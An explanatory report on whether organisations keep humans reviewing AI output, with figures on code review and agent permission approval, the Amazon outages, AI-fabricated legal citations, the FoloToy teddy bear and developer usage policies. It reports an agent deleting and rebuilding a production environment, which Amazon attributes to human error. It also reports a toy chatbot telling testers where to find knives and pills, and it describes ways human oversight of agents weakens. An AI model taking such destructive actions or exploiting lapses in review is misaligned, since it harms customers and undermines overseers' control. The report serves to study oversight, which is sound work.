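Meta has also treated Europe differently in its product reviews. Under the 2025 plan, decisions about products and user data in the EU stayed with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, and NPR concluded that EU users might be somewhat insulated from the automation. EU law gives no such protection to people in South Asia, where APC warns that weaker moderation can lead to violence offline. A Facebook user in Bangladesh who writes in Bengali can appeal, but the DSA doesn't entitle that user to a human-supervised decision or require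 Meta to publish its error rate in Bengali.

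## Companies reviewing AI-written code and documents

Software companies have more reason than Meta to pay people to check AI output, because a faulty software update can take down the company's own product, while a wrong moderation decision mostly harms a user. They also have a lot to check, because programmers adopted AI agents early. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and tests the result with little guidance between steps.

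People can check an agent's work at two points. While it works, the agent can ask permission before each command. When it finishes, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's code. In code review, another engineer reads the pull request, asks for any corrections and approves it before the change goes into the product.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company originally set its agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval of every file change and command. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that customers review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Mitchell and colleagues explain that testing before release can't replace such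 review because agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. They add that thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford.

### When output doubles and reviewers' hours don't

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for code review and spends 20 minutes on each of 120 changes. One change in 20 has a fault. In the simple model of review, with τ at 10 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of faults in 10 minutes and 86% in 20. The team then adopts an agent and writes 240 changes a week, with the same fault rate and the same 40 hours for review.

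| What the team does | Faults written per week | Faults missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent: 20 minutes on each change | 6 | 0.8 |
| Spends 10 minutes on each change | 12 | 4.4 |
| Reads a random half for 20 minutes, accepts the rest unread | 12 | 6.8 |
| Reads half, and software finds 40% of the faults in the rest | 12 | 4.4 |
| Reads each for 20 minutes and lets the others wait | 12 | 0.8, but the queue grows by 120 changes a week |

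If the team reads faster, it misses more than five times as many faults as before. That is still better than reading a random half of the changes carefully, because reviewers find the most faults in their first few minutes on each change. Automated review makes up the difference only if it finds at least 40% of the faults in the changes nobody reads. Letting changes wait for review keeps quality up, but after four weeks a new change would wait another four weeks for a reviewer, and the company would get little benefit from the agent.

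A team can do better than the third row by choosing the riskiest changes to read. Reading faster can give worse results than the second row shows, because an engineer who needs ten minutes to understand a change will find almost nothing in a ten-minute review.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the product each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

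The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 46%.

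The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

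Applying these shares to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 gives a rough idea of how the work changed:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

In total, people therefore commented on more pull requests than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those approvals were nominal review, because their data showed when reviewers responded but not how long they spent reading.

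AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a final decision, after adjusting for size, author and month. Before the surge, nine in ten of the pull requests that drew a reviewer's comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall speed recovered mainly because more work bypassed human reviewers. Late in the period, the company began letting software approve some pull requests outright.

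The company was under pressure to produce more, but it wasn't short of money. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At an assumed $100 an hour, $856 would pay for more than eight hours of an engineer's time, or nearly 12 minutes of review for each of the month's 44 pull requests. The company had set a target for output but, as far as the study reports, had no target for how thoroughly people checked it.

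### Whether reversals reveal missed defects

Engineers can reverse a change that causes trouble. If weaker review had let many more faults through, reversals would likely have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers were busier in general, and there was no clear sign of extra repairs.

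These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence that reviewers and software together caught as many defects as before. A reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change instead of writing a fix. Reversals therefore don't reflect security holes that no attacker has found yet, or code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to modify next year.

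AI may also have held down the number of reversals by making fixes easier to write. Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, more than any other type of work, while reversals rose 1.4-fold. Developers may have been fixing faulty new changes that they would once have reversed, or clearing a backlog of old bugs. The company's issue tracker might have shown which, but the researchers had no access to it.

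The share of changes that a company reverses can also fall while the number of reversals rises. If a company goes from 20 reversals in 1,000 changes to 50 in 3,100, the share drops from 2% to 1.6%, but its customers may have run into two and a half times as many faults.

The company could measure missed defects more directly by having engineers carefully read a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed. Reading 200 of them for 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. If 5% of the unreviewed changes were faulty, a sample of that size would be enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

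### Approving an agent's actions

Individual programmers also decide how closely to watch an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's products. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approved all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

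Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and may be a sensible use of attention. But the experienced group leaves out people who gave up on the agent early, perhaps because they trusted it less. Anthropic also acknowledges that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

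Many interruptions have little to do with safety. The Decoder reports that users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they gave context or corrections in about 3% of the agent's turns.

Users can step in only if they are watching and have time to act. A programmer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but not one that deletes a database in a second. By January 2026, one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes, while the equivalent figure in October was under 25 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models had some form of human oversight for 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex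 ones, such as writing a compiler.

Users who must approve every step can develop approval fatigue and stop reading the requests after a long run of harmless ones. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and suspects that many click without reading. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

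Much better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

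The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses. Their mistakes had no consequences in the test environment, and programmers may guard their own company's data more closely. Anthropic also published the result in support of a change to its product. Even so, a safety case that relied on users to approve each command would need strong evidence that they do far better than this at work.

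Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Requiring the testers' approval as well would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Auto mode is now the default for individual and team customers, and Anthropic no longer charges them for the computing it uses. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes command-by-command review as a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Anthropic says that among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. Each of those needs code review, so removing command-by-command review makes companies rely more on code review.

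Programmers pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Asking people about fewer, bigger choices may therefore improve review in the same amount of time. But according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan exactly and that code is correct if it passes its tests, which weakens this approach.

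Reviewers of finished code can be misled in a similar way. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes an analysis of AI developers by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. Agents submit their code with an explanation of what they did and why, and reviewers tend to accept that explanation, so the RobotCorp team planned to have reviewers first read the code without it. The researchers also describe how oversight can weaken through decisions that each seem reasonable, such as keeping review rules unchanged while pull requests multiply or dropping monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They worked from public descriptions, so they identified ways oversight could fail but did not measure how often it does.

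### Amazon's outages

Amazon builds coding tools and uses them on its own systems. It loses sales as soon as its online shop fails, so the simple model predicts that it would restore review faster than an insurer or a social media platform would. In early 2026 several news outlets reported that it had done so, but Amazon disputes an important part of their reports.

The first incident was in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. Kiro deleted the tool's environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to excerpts of the newspaper's reporting in Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. Amazon blames a person who had set access permissions wrongly, and says the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions.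 It still added more safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, and reports that he told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

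Amazon denies having such a rule, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). In its own statement, Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

The note and the denial could both be genuine if Treadwell announced a rule that Amazon then withdrew or never enforced. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the note or later records. The peer review that Amazon introduced after December doesn't contradict the denial, because it covers access to production systems whether or not an engineer uses AI.

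There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its checks in general. Roytburg cites internal documents in which Treadwell admitted that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. An early version of one document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but somebody deleted this before the meeting. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that temporary restrictions applied to about 335 systems. Amazon therefore seems to have added review after losing sales, whether or not it singled out AI.

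Amazon's own explanation also describes a failure of human review, in which an engineer acted on the AI tool's wrong advice instead of checking it. A rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed this error because the engineer made the change.

There is little evidence on whether cost pressure weakens code review. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more incidents needing a rapid response. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January alone. But these incidents were less severe than the ones in March, and the engineers did not say that anyone had stopped reviewing code.

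Senior sign-off would also take a lot of time. If ten junior engineers each submitted 44 pull requests a month, the rate at the company that He and colleagues studied, a senior engineer who spent ten minutes reviewing each one would need 73 hours, nearly half of a working month. A deadline would give that engineer a strong reason to skim.

### Invented sources at two wealthy firms

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing legal citations that AI had made up. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the firm's office manual required lawyers to check every AI-generated answer and citation independently before sending anything outside the firm. Its training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything".

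Lawyers also had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished them. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the letter from Andrew Dietderich, a partner, who admitted that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy and that the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the errors. Some of the other mistakes appeared to be at least partly human.

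Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to check everything, so the firm that made the errors in effect got a second review it hadn't paid for. When a doctor signs an AI-drafted note about a patient, there is no opposing side looking for mistakes.

Cost is a poor explanation for this failure. If the motion had 40 citations and a lawyer needed five minutes to look up each one, checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes, and a firm that bills by the hour could normally charge the client for that time. The lawyers may have been short of time because the motion was an emergency, or each may have assumed that someone else had checked. Dietderich's letter, as reported, does not explain why they broke the rules.

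In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report worth about A$440,000 for Australia's federal employment department. The report was about an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors, and the corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

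The refund doesn't show which checks Deloitte required or who skipped them. Cost pressure is a somewhat more plausible explanation here than at the law firm, because on a fixed fee every hour of checking would reduce the consultancy's profit. But Deloitte could easily have afforded to look up the references. At both firms, the missing check would have cost little compared with the price of the work and the damage to the firm's reputation, so tight budgets can't be the only reason organisations skip review.

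Incomplete checking seems to be common. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for *The state of AI* (2025). Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. The survey predates most of today's coding agents, and respondents may not know what their colleagues check. Full review is also a demanding standard. At the software company with the order to double output, 11% of pull requests got no human review even before the order.

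## Contracts: usage policies, audits and the FoloToy suspension

Many organisations in McKinsey's survey checked only part of what their AI produced. A developer that wants more checking can require it by contract. Frontier developers don't yet supply the safety application conditions that Barrett and colleagues recommend, so usage policies are the closest substitute. Customers accept these policies when they sign up, and developers can cut off customers who break them.

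### What the policies require

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on human review. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who may rely on it, or before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, the authority to change the output and any licence the law requires. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI was involved. The rules cover 11 areas, including medical treatment, insurance, credit, hiring and public benefits. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the effective date as November 12, 2026.

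Anthropic's rules exempt some favourable decisions from human review. An insurer may let the company's model, Claude, approve care that a clinician has ordered, but a person must review a refusal or a partial approval. Medicare's pilot makes a similar distinction. Anthropic also exempts internal drafts and summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation, so many AI-written notes of medical appointments probably need no review under its rules.

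In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited these rules to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The rules now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and list 12 such areas. They also require "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" when customers offer tailored advice that needs a licence. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate", or specify what a reviewer must know or be able to change.

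Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and insurance. Google has set stricter rules for developers who connect their products to its Gemini models. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned any use in clinical practice or for medical advice, and any service aimed at people under 18. A 2025 copy of those terms kept the medical ban.

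A company that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, may face no such rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Effective November 12, 2026 | Effective November 20, 2026 | Modified December 17, 2024 | MIT licence, January 2025 |
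| Human review | High-risk advice and decisions, except some favourable ones | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights | No rule |
| Reviewer's qualifications | Training or experience, plus any licence the law requires | Licensed professional for advice that needs a licence | No rule | No rule |
| Disclosure of AI | High-risk advice and decisions, and all consumer chatbots | No general rule, but no deceit or false credentials | No general rule, but no passing off AI content as human to deceive | No rule |
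| Examples of banned uses | Criminal justice decisions, weapons | Political campaigning, real-money gambling | Phishing, tracking people without consent | None |

None of the three usage policies sets a minimum review time or requires customers to keep records of their reviews. A doctor who clicked through a hundred recommendations an hour might satisfy OpenAI's and Google's wording. Anthropic could argue that such quick reviews weren't meaningful, but only if it found out about them.

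### The FoloToy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it allowed other companies to build children's products on its models. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, asked OpenAI about this, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which required customers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to graphic sexual or violent content. OpenAI had therefore written the safeguards it assumed into its policies and left the customer to provide them.

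PIRG bought four AI toys and fully tested three. Its researchers asked about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, told them where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In the longer conversations, it discussed sex in graphic detail and brought up sexual topics the researchers hadn't mentioned.

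The other two toys, Curio's Grok and the Miko 3 robot, deflected more of the questions. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, the difference probably came from the safeguards each toymaker had added. But PIRG couldn't establish exactly which models the other toys ran. Its researchers were also adults who pressed the subject, and CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that they acknowledged a child was unlikely to ask the same follow-up questions.

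PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. The next day it said that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, according to Futurism. FoloToy later described the pause as a choice and not a regulatory requirement.

FoloToy resumed sales on November 24, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". The company said it had strengthened its content filters and child-safety rules. It also appeared to have replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

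In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. It is unclear how the company could have offered the model. It may have advertised a model it didn't have, or got access through another account or a reseller. Since November 2026 OpenAI has required its approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, which could make access through a reseller harder.

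The suspension also couldn't affect the other models that Kumma's owners could choose. The bear gave PIRG its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when it was running on a model from the French company Mistral.

No published evidence ties FoloToy's weak safeguards to cost. Paying testers $50 an hour for fifty one-hour conversations would have cost $2,500, about the price of 25 bears. FoloToy could probably have afforded that, so it may not have thought to test long conversations. The case that money shortened the audit is somewhat stronger, because the company resumed sales just before the Christmas season, but it may also have fixed the worst problems in a week by changing models.

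### How developers vet customers

PIRG then tested how easily a company could get access. In March 2026 it reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had asked "no substantive vetting questions" at sign-up and had requested just basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

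The question didn't stop PIRG, which made a simulated teddy bear on each of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic platforms in less than 15 minutes, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Anthropic permits products for minors if the customer follows extra guidelines, so the simulated bear didn't necessarily break its rules. Google told PIRG that it bars developers from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys advertised as running on Gemini. Some of those advertisements could be false.

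Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application, according to the change log in its usage policies. Two weeks after dropping that rule, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead.

Vetting every customer again would cost $25 million if a million signed up in a year and a reviewer spent half an hour on each at $50 an hour. But an AI developer could ask everyone two or three questions and review only those planning a product for children or a high-risk use. If that was 2% of customers, the reviews would cost $500,000. Some customers would lie, but a false answer would give the developer clear grounds for suspension. RJ Cross of PIRG told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children.

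### What a developer can see

Kumma's breach should have been relatively easy to spot, because the forbidden content was in the conversation and passed through OpenAI's systems. A customer who skips human review is much harder to catch. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity for violations, but the published accounts record no action against FoloToy before PIRG's report.

Suppose two insurers each send Claude 1,000 patients' files a day and ask whether each patient still qualifies for nursing care. At one, a nurse reads every file and a physician decides each refusal. At the other, software turns Claude's answers straight into letters. Anthropic receives the same requests and returns the same answers in both cases. It might notice the difference if Claude sent the letters itself through a connected tool, but a customer can easily send them from its own software.

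Privacy terms also limit how closely a developer can monitor its customers' use. Under the 2024 Gemini terms, Google could have people read free customers' prompts, but promised not to use paying customers' prompts or answers to improve its products. It still collected some usage details from paying customers, including how often they triggered its safety filters. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, so privacy doesn't rule out enforcement. But few hospitals would want a software supplier's staff to read patients' files to check on doctors.

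A company that tries a model in the consumer app and then builds on the developer interface may also have fewer safeguards than it realises, because the app's protections may not carry over. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether toymakers had to use them.

When a deployer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer can't count requests, notice a banned use or switch the model off. The usage policy Meta has attached to its downloadable Llama models bans, among other things, practising medicine or law without a licence. To enforce it, Meta would have to hear about a breach from someone else and then go to court. A customer that loses access to a hosted model can also switch to a downloaded one.

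### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can suspend a customer quickly and loses only that customer's fees, but suspension can hurt people who depend on the product. A toymaker can stop selling teddy bears for a week, whereas a hospital that loses a tool in the middle of a shift may put patients at risk. The threat of suspension is therefore least credible against the customers whose mistakes would do the most harm. Milder penalties help, and Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer or slow its access before cutting it off.

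An audit clause would let the developer, or an independent firm, inspect how the deployer reviews outputs. Inspection can be cheap when inadequate review is common. If 10% of decisions had no proper review, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. At 20 minutes per decision and $150 an hour, checking the sample would cost $1,500. That is a trivial amount for a customer that spends $1 million a year on the model, but more than the annual fees of one that spends $100 a month. Auditors also need reliable records, and a deployer that knows the audit date can review more carefully that week.

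The contract could therefore require logs of how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the AI's answer. Software can collect these figures at little cost, and with them outsiders could have learned much of what they want to know about UnitedHealth. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and if managers set a target for overrides, staff will change correct answers to meet it. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors is harder to game, but the deployer needs a reliable way to remove any they miss.

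A staffing minimum fixes how much review the deployer must pay for. In the simple model, a deployer that bore a tenth of the harm did no review and let all 200 errors in 10,000 outputs take effect. Suppose its contract required two minutes per output:

| | No review | Two minutes per output |
|---|---|---|
| Review bill (dollars) | 0 | 20,000 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 74 |
| Deployer's loss from them (dollars) | 20,000 | 7,400 |
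| Others' loss (dollars) | 180,000 | 66,200 |

The rule would save other people about $114,000 but cost the deployer $7,400 overall, so the deployer would comply only if it expected a penalty or reward worth more than $7,400. A minimum also would not guarantee that reviewers paid attention.

The developer could offer that reward as a price discount for verified safeguards. Whether this works depends on the model's price relative to the cost of the reviewers. If the deployer in the example pays $2 per output, or $20,000 in total, a 37% discount would cover its $7,400. If it pays ten cents per output, the total is $1,000, and even a free model wouldn't make review worthwhile. Discounts are therefore more promising for expensive specialist products than for cheap general-purpose models. The developer would still have to pay for verification.

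A developer can offer customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover their losses from specified claims, on the condition that they keep safeguards in place. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, provided they used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. A developer could likewise cover patients' injury claims against hospitals that kept up an agreed level of review.

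An indemnity from the developer would give hospitals a strong reason to keep good records, but injury claims can be very large and the developer would have to charge for the risk. It would also reduce the share of the harm that the hospital bears, so a hospital that met the minimum would have less reason to do more. Many contracts instead require the customer to cover the developer's losses if the customer breaks the rules, but this is worth little if the customer is a small company that couldn't pay.

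Liability caps weaken all of these incentives. Software contracts commonly cap liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a hospital pays $50,000 a year and a faulty model causes it $2 million in losses, the hospital could recover at most 2.5% of those losses from the developer. Where the cap protects both sides, it also limits what the developer can claim from a hospital that skipped the agreed review.

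A contract could remove the liability cap for whichever side drops its safeguards. This costs nothing until something goes wrong, but cautious customers might choose a supplier with easier terms. The injured patient hasn't signed the contract, so whether they can recover damages depends mainly on the law.

### Whether a developer paid by volume will enforce

Many developers charge by usage, which gives them a reason to tolerate customers who skip review. Ten reviewers spending five minutes on each decision can check 960 in an eight-hour day. A deployer with 10,000 decisions to make that day could buy about ten times as many outputs if it stopped checking them. A developer that insisted on review would lose most of those sales unless the deployer hired more reviewers.

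Suspending a customer has a similar cost. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year and costs $40,000 to serve, so cutting it off would lose the developer $60,000. If there is a 1% chance that the customer's conduct causes a scandal costing the developer $3 million, the expected loss from doing nothing is only $30,000. Once a consumer group has published the evidence, the chance of a scandal might rise to 20%, and the expected loss to $600,000. A developer that cared only about money would wait for the publicity and then act fast. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy within about a day of PIRG's report fits that pattern, but an honest company that had only just learned of the problem would have done the same.

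Developers have reasons to act earlier. OpenAI had announced a partnership with the toymaker Mattel five months before PIRG's report, so a scandal about unsafe toys could have cost it much more than FoloToy paid in fees. Developers also vet customers in advance where misuse could be especially serious, as Anthropic does for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI does for national security and law enforcement uses.

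A developer could reduce the conflict by giving enforcement to staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales, or by paying an outside auditor a fixed fee. Neither would stop a suspended customer from moving to a less strict supplier. After the suspension, FoloToy's website for a time listed the bear's software as a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Developers could share the names of suspended customers, but they would need an appeal process to avoid shutting out a company by mistake.

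FoloToy was also probably a very small customer for OpenAI. A developer would find it much harder to enforce its policy by suspending a national insurer for not having anyone read its patients' files, since the fees would be far larger and the insurer would hold the evidence.

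## Liability law: who pays when a safeguard is missing

Liability law determines when one party must compensate another for harm, even if they have no contract. It can give a deployer a reason to keep its reviewers, because the threat of lawsuits raises s, the deployer's share of the harm in the simple model of review.

### How much of the harm comes back to the deployer

Even when court awards are generous, a deployer may pay for little of the harm its AI causes, because few victims win an award. Suppose half of the victims of an AI's errors can trace their loss to the AI, a fifth of those sue, and 60% of those who sue win full compensation. The deployer then pays for 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 6%, of the harm.

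In the model's main example, a deployer does no review unless it bears more than 10% of the harm. So few victims sue that it bears only 6%, even if courts fully compensate everyone who wins, so it reviews nothing. If twice as many victims sued, its share would rise to 12%, it would spend about 22 seconds reviewing each output, and missed errors would fall from 200 to 167. If the number of lawsuits stayed the same, courts would have to award each winner about 17 times the loss to make the deployer bear all the harm.

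A deployer may also be unable to pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company with $50,000 in assets that causes $1 million of harm can pay for at most 5% of it, whatever a court orders.

### When a rule for one company weakens another

Putting more of the burden on the deployer can also change what the developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as healthcare. They study minimum safety standards rather than lawsuits. The game has five steps:

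1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. In some versions the split is fixed in advance.
3. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance.
4. The specialist adds to that investment or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. The finished product earns revenue that rises with its safety and performance.

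The simplest version leaves out performance. If the developer brings safety to b and the specialist raises it to f, the developer pays b², the specialist pays (f − b)², and the product earns f. The table shows the results for this version when the two split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
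| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50, specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without rules, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the law requires the finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all of it. The developer saves its whole safety budget and loses little revenue. Both companies obey the law, but safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. With a minimum of 0.38, it falls by almost a quarter.

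A rule can backfire in this way only if it is weak, meaning its minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the safety-only game, some weak rule on the specialist backfires under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful rules widens as the developer's share grows. When performance counts too, the result holds if both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

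The last row of the table shows why the developer and the specialist might welcome rules that bind them both. Each would gain if the other invested more, but the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking a promise to invest. The developer knows this, so it invests less too. A legal minimum for each company's investment makes their promises credible.

The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, but a clinician can't easily make up for an AI that invents plausible drug doses. The model also assumes that companies comply, but a deployer can appear to comply by conducting reviews in name only. Laufer wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes. But the same free-riding could arise under liability. If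 only the hospital pays when an AI-written note injures a patient, the developer has less to gain from preventing the error.

### American law on missing watchers and guards

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and began to leak. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody asked the crews of nearby tugs to use their pumps, and the barge sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. He held that the barge should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

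Hand's test counts the whole loss, including losses to strangers. In the simple model, it would require 4.6 minutes of review per output, the amount a deployer would choose if it bore all the harm. A hospital that allowed only 1.8 minutes would be negligent. But to prove this, a patient would need to know how often the AI was wrong and how quickly reviewers found its errors, which the hospital may never have measured.

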